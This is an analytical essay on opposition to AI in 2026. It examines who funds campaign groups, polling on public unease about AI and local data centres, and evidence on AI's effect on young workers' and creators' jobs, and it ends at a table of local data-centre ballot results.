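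Greenfield has a better argument about what the coalition wants. The coalition proposes a global organisation with exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research, and says the model could extend to climate and the "digital public sphere". Someone who distrusts large governments can reasonably find that alarming, regardless of who funds the campaign.

Greenfield also portrays Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, as an opportunist who moved from wild-animal welfare to AI. But in the interview he quotes, she says she took up the cause after seeing "such support among the American public". If she is right, the public was worried before her group existed. Greenfield calls AI "a legitimate concern", and one Free Republic reader replied that, "if one likes electricity", pausing data centres for a while would be reasonable.

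Foreign accounts may well amplify the anger online, and the investor Kevin O'Leary blamed China for the opposition to his data centre in Utah. Some of the online outrage is certainly fake, such as that on the Facebook spam pages, although the pages' owners seem to want advertising money. Planning meetings are much harder to fake, because neighbours have to turn up in person and officials often know them.

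### Who pays

Wealthy donors do support part of the movement. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Musk in 2015, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million at the time. One of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, also backs ControlAI and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Critics could fairly ask about a conflict of interest, but he is unlikely to want the whole industry to fail.

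Some other campaigns, such as PauseAI UK, have much less money. Others have different backers, such as the record labels' trade body behind Stealing Isn't Innovation. National organisations help some opponents of data centres. In December 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch and more than 200 other groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data centres.

Money and professional organisers explain some of the movement's reach, especially in Washington and Westminster, but they don't show that its supporters are insincere. A rich donor can pay for staff, a website and a meeting with an MP, but the MP still decides whether to sign.

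OpenAI has tried to find out whether a competitor was paying its critics. In 2025, while Musk was suing the company, it subpoenaed several nonprofits and asked about their links to him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for California's safety law, said that Musk did not fund the group and accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted transparency about who was behind its opponents. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said he would have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if the company had simply asked.

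## Do most people share the opposition, and does it decide their vote?

Whoever pays for the campaigns, most Americans share some of their unease about AI. That doesn't mean they want the same limits, or that they vote on the issue. Polls measure three different things:

- Dislike of AI. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.
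- Support for a particular limit. Gallup asks whether people favour or oppose building a data centre in their area to support AI.
- Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks which issue Congress should make its top priority.

A voter may be more concerned than excited about AI, oppose a data centre, and still choose a candidate entirely on health care. A headline that called her an "anti-AI voter" would wrongly suggest that AI decided her vote.

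### How many Americans dislike AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls of people who had signed up to take surveys, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

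All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. These are the details of four:

| Pollster | Dates and sample (2026) | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | More harm, more good, or a middle answer | Nearly 40% more harm, 9% more good |
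| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | More harm or more good | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | A scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good" for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer. Without that option, many of them would have had to pick a side, and Quinnipiac's result suggests that a fair number would have picked the positive one. So it can be true both that only 9% of Americans are excited about AI and that a third expect it to do more good than harm.

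Pew's question is useful because Pew has asked it since 2021, when the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. They now do so by more than five to one. (In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable.)

Fear of extinction is also common, at least in a mild form. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". About half of them were only somewhat concerned, and the word "potentially" makes the statement easy to accept. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, so most Americans don't rank the dangers as PauseAI does.

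The same poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which fits Dario Amodei's view that the industry faces a crisis of trust.

### Which limits they support

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March and found that 71% opposed a data centre in their area and 27% favoured one. Of all respondents, 48% were strongly opposed. Fewer people, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that 18-point difference is well outside the poll's margin of error of four percentage points.

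Gallup's wording may have widened that gap. It described the nuclear plant as a way to provide electricity, which everybody uses, and the data centre as supporting AI, which many people dislike. Men account for most of the gap. About 68% of men opposed the data centre and only 38% opposed the nuclear plant, while the figures for women were closer, at 76% and 67%.

At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens about data centres and let them answer "neutral", which 30% did. Opposition (49%) and support (21%) were both lower than in Gallup's poll, but opponents still outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, nearly the same ratio as Gallup found. The 49% figure is the better guide to how many people might turn up at a planning meeting, since people who would answer "neutral" are unlikely to attend.

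*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

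Most people want to slow AI down rather than abolish it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Support was higher, at 86%, for independent safety standards, even if these delayed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans preferred slower development to a halt.

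This is good news for groups that want regulation. It is less good for Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, tested how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies:

- Offered required safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban.
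- Offered a temporary ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation.

The institute has an interest in showing that voters want standards, and a real debate would offer more than two options. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because a campaigner could accurately report that 63% of voters prefer a ban and an AI company could accurately put the figure at 21%.

The Economist's claim that about 40% of American voters want to ban AI from most industries needs the same caution. The source of the figure is unclear, so readers can't check what other answers the poll offered. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding that 30% think companies should stop developing powerful systems, since a ban across most industries would go further and would presumably cover chatbots that people already use at work. The question could easily have had only two options,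 so the result is weak evidence that two in five voters would support such a law.

Support for data centres also depends on their effect on energy bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it, a far more favourable result than Gallup's. But support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to respondents' energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

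The first $5 therefore reduced support for the data centre more than the next $45 did. People seem to object to paying anything for someone else's data centre, which is what residents say at planning hearings. This pattern suggests that a company could win back some support by promising to cover the full cost of its electricity, if people believe the promise.

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, includes two questions that happen to test the effect of wording. When asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18% of people were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When asked about "the future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The answer options also differed, so the reference to society explains only part of the change. But Second Raven's newsletter post *What Do People Really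 Think About AI?* reports a similar pattern, in which most people think of AI as part of their own daily life and mostly like it, while those who think about its effects on society are much more sceptical.

### Whether AI decides votes

The Economist's other figure, that AI ranks 29th of 39 election issues, comes from the same Blue Rose presentation. Blue Rose surveyed online panels in early 2026, so the ranking was several months old when the magazine used it in June. In the presentation, Blue Rose also said that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

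Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* pointed out that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion in Blue Rose's ranking of issues by importance. But AI still ranked only 29th.

In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) let 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts name only one issue, and 1% chose AI. Limiting people to one issue gives nearly every issue a low share, though. Housing also got 1%, and the conflict with Iran got 2%.

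Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a major election issue. In Punchbowl News' spring survey of them, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% thought the cost of living would be.

AI still ranked well below voters' main concerns at the election. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the vote, cited an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. It also cited a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Voters could be as hostile to data centres as they had been in March and still care more about living costs.

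AI's salience clearly rose during 2025. It is unclear whether it rose further between January and November 2026, because the pollsters used different questions and lists of issues. For example, the war in Iran got 2% in Navigator's poll but was near the top of Gallup's list five months later. Some of that change may be real, and some probably comes from the polls' different formats.

A small group of voters can still decide an election, but only a very close one. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 1% of them, or 3,000, choose mainly on AI. If two-thirds of them, rather than half, back the candidate who wants limits, that candidate gains a margin of 1,000 votes, or a third of a percentage point. In a town with a data-centre proposal, the share of people who vote mainly on AI could be many times higher, and a national poll would not show it.

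It is also hard to vote on AI when neither party has a clear position. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That is a preference about candidates, but it doesn't show that anyone would abandon their party over it. Polls also disagree about which party voters trust on AI:

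- Quinnipiac's registered voters favoured the Democrats by 42% to 29%.
- A New York Times/Siena poll gave the Republicans a small lead, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans, and 39% who said neither party would do a good job.

All three polls date from September. The AP-NORC result is probably the most informative because the poll counted distrust of both parties as an answer, while Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

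ScienceBlog quotes Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could gain by offering a convincing approach.

To estimate how much a party could gain, Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 political videos in surveys between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos that attacked AI companies in populist terms increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But the firm works for Democrats, and a survey taken straight after a video is weak evidence of how viewers will vote months later, when they will also have seen the other side's advertisements. A more accurate video might also have persuaded fewer people. The sample script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, whereas Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects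 displacement of up to 9% over about ten years.

### Age, income and party

Young adults use AI most, and the shift against it was especially pronounced among them in the survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026). Semafor reports that nearly half of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. But when Blue Rose asked about AI's future development, people under 35 were the most optimistic age group and those over 65 the least. A student might like the technology but dread what it will do to her first job, so her answer may depend on which of these the question brings to mind.

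Opposition to local data centres varied little by income or age. Gallup found that about 71% of people in households earning under $50,000 opposed one, compared with 67% in those earning $100,000 or more. The groups were small enough that this difference could be chance.

Political leaning matters more, and the gap seems to be growing. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%, but had risen to 61% among liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

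Opinions about how fast AI is advancing show a similar change. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Part of the change may come from differences between the two pollsters' methods.

One possible cause is Donald Trump, who has resisted calls to slow AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Republicans who trust him may be adopting his view, and Democrats may be reacting against it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

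Even so, the parties are much closer on AI than on most contested issues. About 63% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, compared with 75% of Democrats, so a Republican councillor who votes against one is siding with most of her party.

### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

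*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, so lack of experience with AI doesn't explain the difference. Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". An office worker in a rich country may have more to lose from AI that writes reports, while people in a country short of doctors and teachers may see AI as help they can't otherwise get. These explanations are plausible but untested. Another weakness is that international surveys that recruit online mostly reach richer and better-educated people in poorer countries.

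Campaigners can reasonably say that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but there does not seem to be a global majority against it.

### People who dislike AI and use it anyway

Americans are using AI more but liking it less. In February 2026, 49% of adults told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that the question had changed, so the true increase may be somewhat larger or smaller. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Among people under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected negative effects on society, so at least 14% did both.

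AI is also common at work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put daily use at work at 23% in November 2025, up from 15% that April. The two organisations may have counted different workers or different tools.

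People's use of AI is only partial evidence of what they think about it, although AI companies could argue that it shows their real opinion. Someone who opens ChatGPT every evening by choice presumably gets something from it, and the boycott campaigns have persuaded few such people to stop. But an employee may use AI because her manager expects it, or because colleagues who use it work faster. She can also find a chatbot helpful and believe that the technology will harm society, just as a commuter can drive to work and want less traffic. If she stopped, she would lose a real convenience and barely reduce total use.

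A person's use of AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether they would accept limits on AI companies. Many users support limits, and so do some enthusiasts. In the Annenberg survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### Lasting division or passing mood

Some evidence suggests the dislike will last. Pew's ratio has worsened over five years, during which most Americans first encountered generative AI. Quinnipiac's result hardly moved between March and September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good. The September poll followed a burst of warnings about extinction, so the steady result suggests that opinion doesn't simply follow the headlines.

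By contrast, surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening in 2026, and one year of decline is not enough to establish a trend.

Opinions about unpopular buildings can change slowly. In 2001, 63% of Americans told Gallup they opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and in 2026, 53% did. Gallup has asked about data centres only once so far.

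To find out whether the hostility is a passing mood or a lasting division, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same questions for several years and record how their circumstances changed. A passing mood should fade among people who start using AI every day, or who find that a nearby data centre did not raise their bills. If the division is lasting, people would keep their opinion after their circumstances changed, and Democrats and Republicans with similar jobs and bills would move further apart. Blue Rose could also repeat its ranking of the same 39 issues before the 2028 presidential election, to find out whether voters have started to care more about AI or only complain about it more often.

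## Is AI already taking jobs and creators' income?

Voters may come to care more about AI if it takes their work. Many opponents say it already has. People at the December march in London feared for their jobs, and illustrators say that clients now use image generators instead of hiring them. The Economist's June leader called the common view that AI is already causing lay-offs "probably wrong". The opponents and The Economist could both be right, because a graduate who never gets a first job and an illustrator who gets fewer commissions lose income without being laid off.

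### Lay-offs that companies blame on AI

The most quoted count comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, whose economists found 208,000 lay-offs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in September 2026, so by this count AI accounts for roughly 0.3% of lay-offs.

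The count relies on the reasons companies give for job cuts. To please investors, an executive may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales. Another may replace staff with software and call it a reorganisation to avoid bad publicity. A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI before the AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, said in April that the money for the jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves.

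Challenger's monthly figures are a good reason to distrust employers' claims that AI caused their job cuts. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop. AI did not become less capable over the summer, but a few large companies may have made their announcements in the same month, or AI may have become a less fashionable explanation.

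Lay-offs in general are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record, so *The Economist* was right that AI had not caused a general wave of lay-offs. In September it ran another article headlined "The jobs apocalypse is postponed".

Job losses from AI may only have been postponed, since companies often put off replacing people until they have to save money. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Goldman forecasts that AI will displace more workers after 2027. The writer Richard Hanania doubts that managers will ever cut as many jobs as the technology allows, partly because they like having "people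 to boss around".

People who lose a job to AI may struggle to find another. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that their search takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are worst affected.

### The construction jobs

Goldman also estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that data centres use has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole. Subtracting the 208,000 lay-offs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the 319,000 is an estimate of jobs above a trend at one time, while the lay-off count adds up announcements over three and a half years. The lay-off count also leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Using a model that tries to include such losses, Goldman estimated that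 AI was reducing employment by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month in June.

The building boom has created construction jobs and is probably AI's largest measurable effect on American hiring so far. But these jobs are temporary, and few graphic designers can quickly retrain as electricians.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of lost opportunities comes from payroll records. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford University use data from ADP, a payroll company. In the June 2026 release, which covered 4.6 million workers, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was falling by 3.8% a year. ADP Research then reported a fall of 4.3% in the year to June. Employment across all ages in those jobs fell by only 0.2%.

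A job is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, whether or not the employer uses AI. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

The fullest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen), published in August 2026, follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and groups their full-time employees by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

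Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but not dismissing more of them. Young workers left those jobs at a lower rate than before, and base pay barely changed. A study that looked only at dismissals or salaries would therefore have missed most of the effect.

They also used data that Anthropic publishes about its chatbot Claude to compare ways of using AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly ask Claude to do a task for them. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mainly ask Claude to help with their own work. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the fall, though Claude users may not be typical of people who use AI at work.

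### How a large loss disappears in the average

A town with 100,000 workers can illustrate why the overall figures look so stable. Suppose 8,000 of them are aged 22 to 25, 57% of this group work in exposed jobs, as in the payroll study, and employment among older workers stays the same.

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 4,560 | 4,058 | −11% |
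| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 3,440 | 3,784 | +10% |
| All aged 22–25 | 8,000 | 7,842 | −2% |
| Aged 26 and over | 92,000 | 92,000 | 0% |
| Everybody | 100,000 | 99,842 | −0.2% |

The town has lost 0.2% of its jobs, which is small enough to look like a normal fluctuation. But if exposed jobs for young people had grown as fast as the others, there would be 5,016 of them instead of 4,058. The town-wide figure doesn't show how this shortfall of 958 jobs affects the graduates who trained for them. Similarly, a small trade such as translation could lose a third of its work without changing the national unemployment rate.

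### How far to trust the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Their own checks give three reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18% to 9%. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education could also hide part of AI's effect.
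- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then fell back. They had returned to their earlier position by November 2022, however, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in the payroll data and only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The 2% was too small to distinguish from chance.

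The third is the most serious. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. The 19% figure may therefore be about right for offices but too high for the whole economy.

### 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published a report with RAISE US, the nonprofit that plans to test wage insurance. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the wider economy it barely changed.

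White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The larger figure of 1.5 million also includes jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, which it might not have. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

RAISE US has a reason to emphasise job losses, since they are the problem it wants to solve.

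In February, Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in the main office industries had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, although their output had grown. Automation would have that effect, but so would companies hiring too many people in 2021 and then finding they could manage without them.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

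Remote work could hurt young workers' job prospects even without AI. Managers can train junior colleagues more easily in person than on video calls, so companies may prefer experienced people for remote jobs. This effect is hard to separate from that of AI because many jobs, such as software development, are both easy to do from home and exposed to AI.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work, each considered alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

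The timing also favours remote work over AI as an explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But the newsletter also suggests that the two causes may work together. A manager who already sends a junior employee written instructions and gets a file back could send the same instructions to a chatbot.

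*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment figures. Unemployment among young graduates rose in occupations that people can do remotely, such as software engineering. In other occupations, such as mechanical engineering, it soon returned to normal relative to older graduates' unemployment. Emanuel and her co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the period it covers ended before the most recent AI systems came into use.

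Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce Lambert and Schindler's method with the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and remote work can't easily explain that. The gap hardly changed when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, so rates don't explain much of it either.

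The payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, although the big shift to remote work happened years earlier. This points towards AI as the cause, but less firmly than it seems. If companies cut their hiring of 22-year-olds in one year and never restored it, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 would keep falling for about four years, as the larger groups hired earlier turned 26. A single shock in 2022 could therefore still be widening the gap in 2026. If the gap keeps growing in 2027 and 2028, a single shock in 2022 will become a much less plausible explanation.

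AI and remote work have probably both reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet reliably measured how much each contributed.

### What creators have measurably lost

The payroll study includes only full-time employees, so it leaves out most illustrators, translators and novelists, who work for themselves. Online freelance marketplaces are a better source for these workers because they record each job and payment.

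Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied one such marketplace, Upwork, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They compared freelancers in trades that AI could affect with freelancers in other trades, before and after new tools appeared. After ChatGPT's release, writers and editors got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. After image generators became available, designers and image editors got about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less. Freelancers with good reviews and long experience were affected too.

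Job advertisements fell further. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed more than a million posts on a freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The study counted posts rather than payments, and clients may have moved to another website or gone back to freelancers they already knew. Still, both studies found losses soon after the tools appeared, which makes a slow change such as the growth of remote work an unlikely cause.

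Translators were competing with machines before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated in 2025 that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so the estimate is weak evidence of generative AI's effect. But it suggests that a translation tool can take work from professionals even when it is worse than they are.

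For musicians, the measured loss from streaming is small. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that these attracted only about 0.5% of streams. Most of those streams were fraudulent, and Deezer does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraud. If a service divides royalties by streams, human musicians would have lost at most about 0.5% of the total. This estimate excludes people who write background music for advertisements and videos, who seem more vulnerable because their clients may not care whether a person made the music.

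No comparable study seems to exist for voice actors. Companies can clone a voice for an audiobook or a training video, but contracts for that work are private, and nobody publishes how many jobs went to AI instead of an actor.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had had almost no effect on earnings or hours among Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism. They linked surveys of these workers to official records of their pay. Employees may be safer than freelancers, because a client can save money by offering less work, without having to dismiss anyone.

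The freelance studies cover the first year or so of tools that have since become much better, so current losses could well be larger. The most recent evidence for a creative trade is Goldman's December 2026 finding that AI is holding back employment in graphic design and marketing. In an August note, the bank said the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

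### What creators say

Surveys cover more trades, but they are less reliable. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed almost 800 of its members about generative AI. About 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to it. Their answers are some evidence, since a translator may know that a client now sends her machine output to correct instead of a text to translate. But members who had lost work had more reason to reply, and freelancers often can't tell why a client stopped sending them work.

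Survey questions about the future measure fear rather than lost income. In the same survey, 78% of illustrators expected AI to reduce their income. When the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 British novelists in 2025, 39% said AI had already hurt their income and 85% expected it to. Treating the second figure as a measure of actual losses would more than double the apparent damage. The actors' union Equity found in 2022 that 93% of audio artists saw AI as a threat to their employment, but that figure doesn't measure lost contracts.

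Creators' incomes were also falling before generative AI. Britain's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society reported in December 2022 that the typical full-time author earned £7,000 a year from writing, about 60% less in real terms than in 2006. A novelist who earns less now than in 2020 may therefore have lost that income for reasons other than AI.

### Forecasts that trade bodies paid for

The largest figures are forecasts. In December 2024, a study commissioned by CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue was at risk by 2028. It also estimated that music and audiovisual creators together would lose €22 billion over five years. The Australian music-rights organisation APRA AMCOS published a similar forecast of 23% for its region.

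These figures depend on assumptions about how often buyers will choose AI-generated work over human work, which nobody knew in 2024. The organisations that paid for the forecasts want governments to make AI companies pay for licences, and a large expected loss helps their case. The forecasts could still be right, but income "at risk" may never be lost, and they are not evidence that the losses have begun.

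The Human Artistry Campaign, which later organised Stealing Isn't Innovation, helped to commission an American forecast in January 2024. The consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives and estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 jobs within three years. That period is almost over, but nobody can properly check the estimate because it counts jobs that only change as well as jobs that disappear.

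### The data that would settle it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent records of everyone's employment, including age and occupation. These would show whether the decline in ADP's data is happening across the whole economy, or whether young people are finding similar jobs at smaller firms. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, researchers would also need to know which employers use AI, for which tasks, and how often their staff work at home. They could then compare, for example, two accountancy firms with the same office rules, only one of which had adopted AI. This comparison could still mislead if struggling firms were quicker to adopt AI. A more convincing test would be a trial that gave the software to similar branches of a large company at randomly chosen times.

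The most useful data on creators' income would be anonymous tax records that follow the same illustrators, translators and voice actors from before 2022. Researchers could compare their earnings with those of self-employed people whose work AI can't do, such as hairdressers. They would also need to include people who left the profession, because an average of only those who stayed would overstate earnings. Clients' records would add the reason for each loss, which tax records lack. If a publisher needed 100 covers in both 2021 and 2026, its accounts could show how many came from illustrators each year and how many from an image generator.

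## Has the opposition won votes and changed laws?

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, and many of the winners had campaigned against data centres. The local measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centres, because people vote for members of Congress for many reasons.

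### Forty local votes for limits

Residents in some states can force a referendum on a decision officials have already made or propose a new rule of their own, called an initiative, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion data centre sought a referendum after the city rezoned four pieces of land for it. They needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote and handed in 1,529. In November, voters rejected all four rezonings.

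Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the 40 results by type:

| What voters did | Number and place | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5: three in Ohio, one each in California and Florida | The town can't approve any data centre. |
| Approved a partial ban | 12: eight in Ohio, three in Kansas, one in Maine | The town can't approve large data centres, or can approve only narrow exceptions. |
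| Approved a moratorium | 3 in Maine | Development stops for six months. |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 in Adams County, Ohio | A developer needs land zoned for a suitable use. |
| Required voter approval | 2: Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin | Projects above a certain size or cost need a public vote. |
| Required a financial guarantee | 1 in Perry, Ohio | Developers who want certain tax breaks must offer the community a guarantee. |
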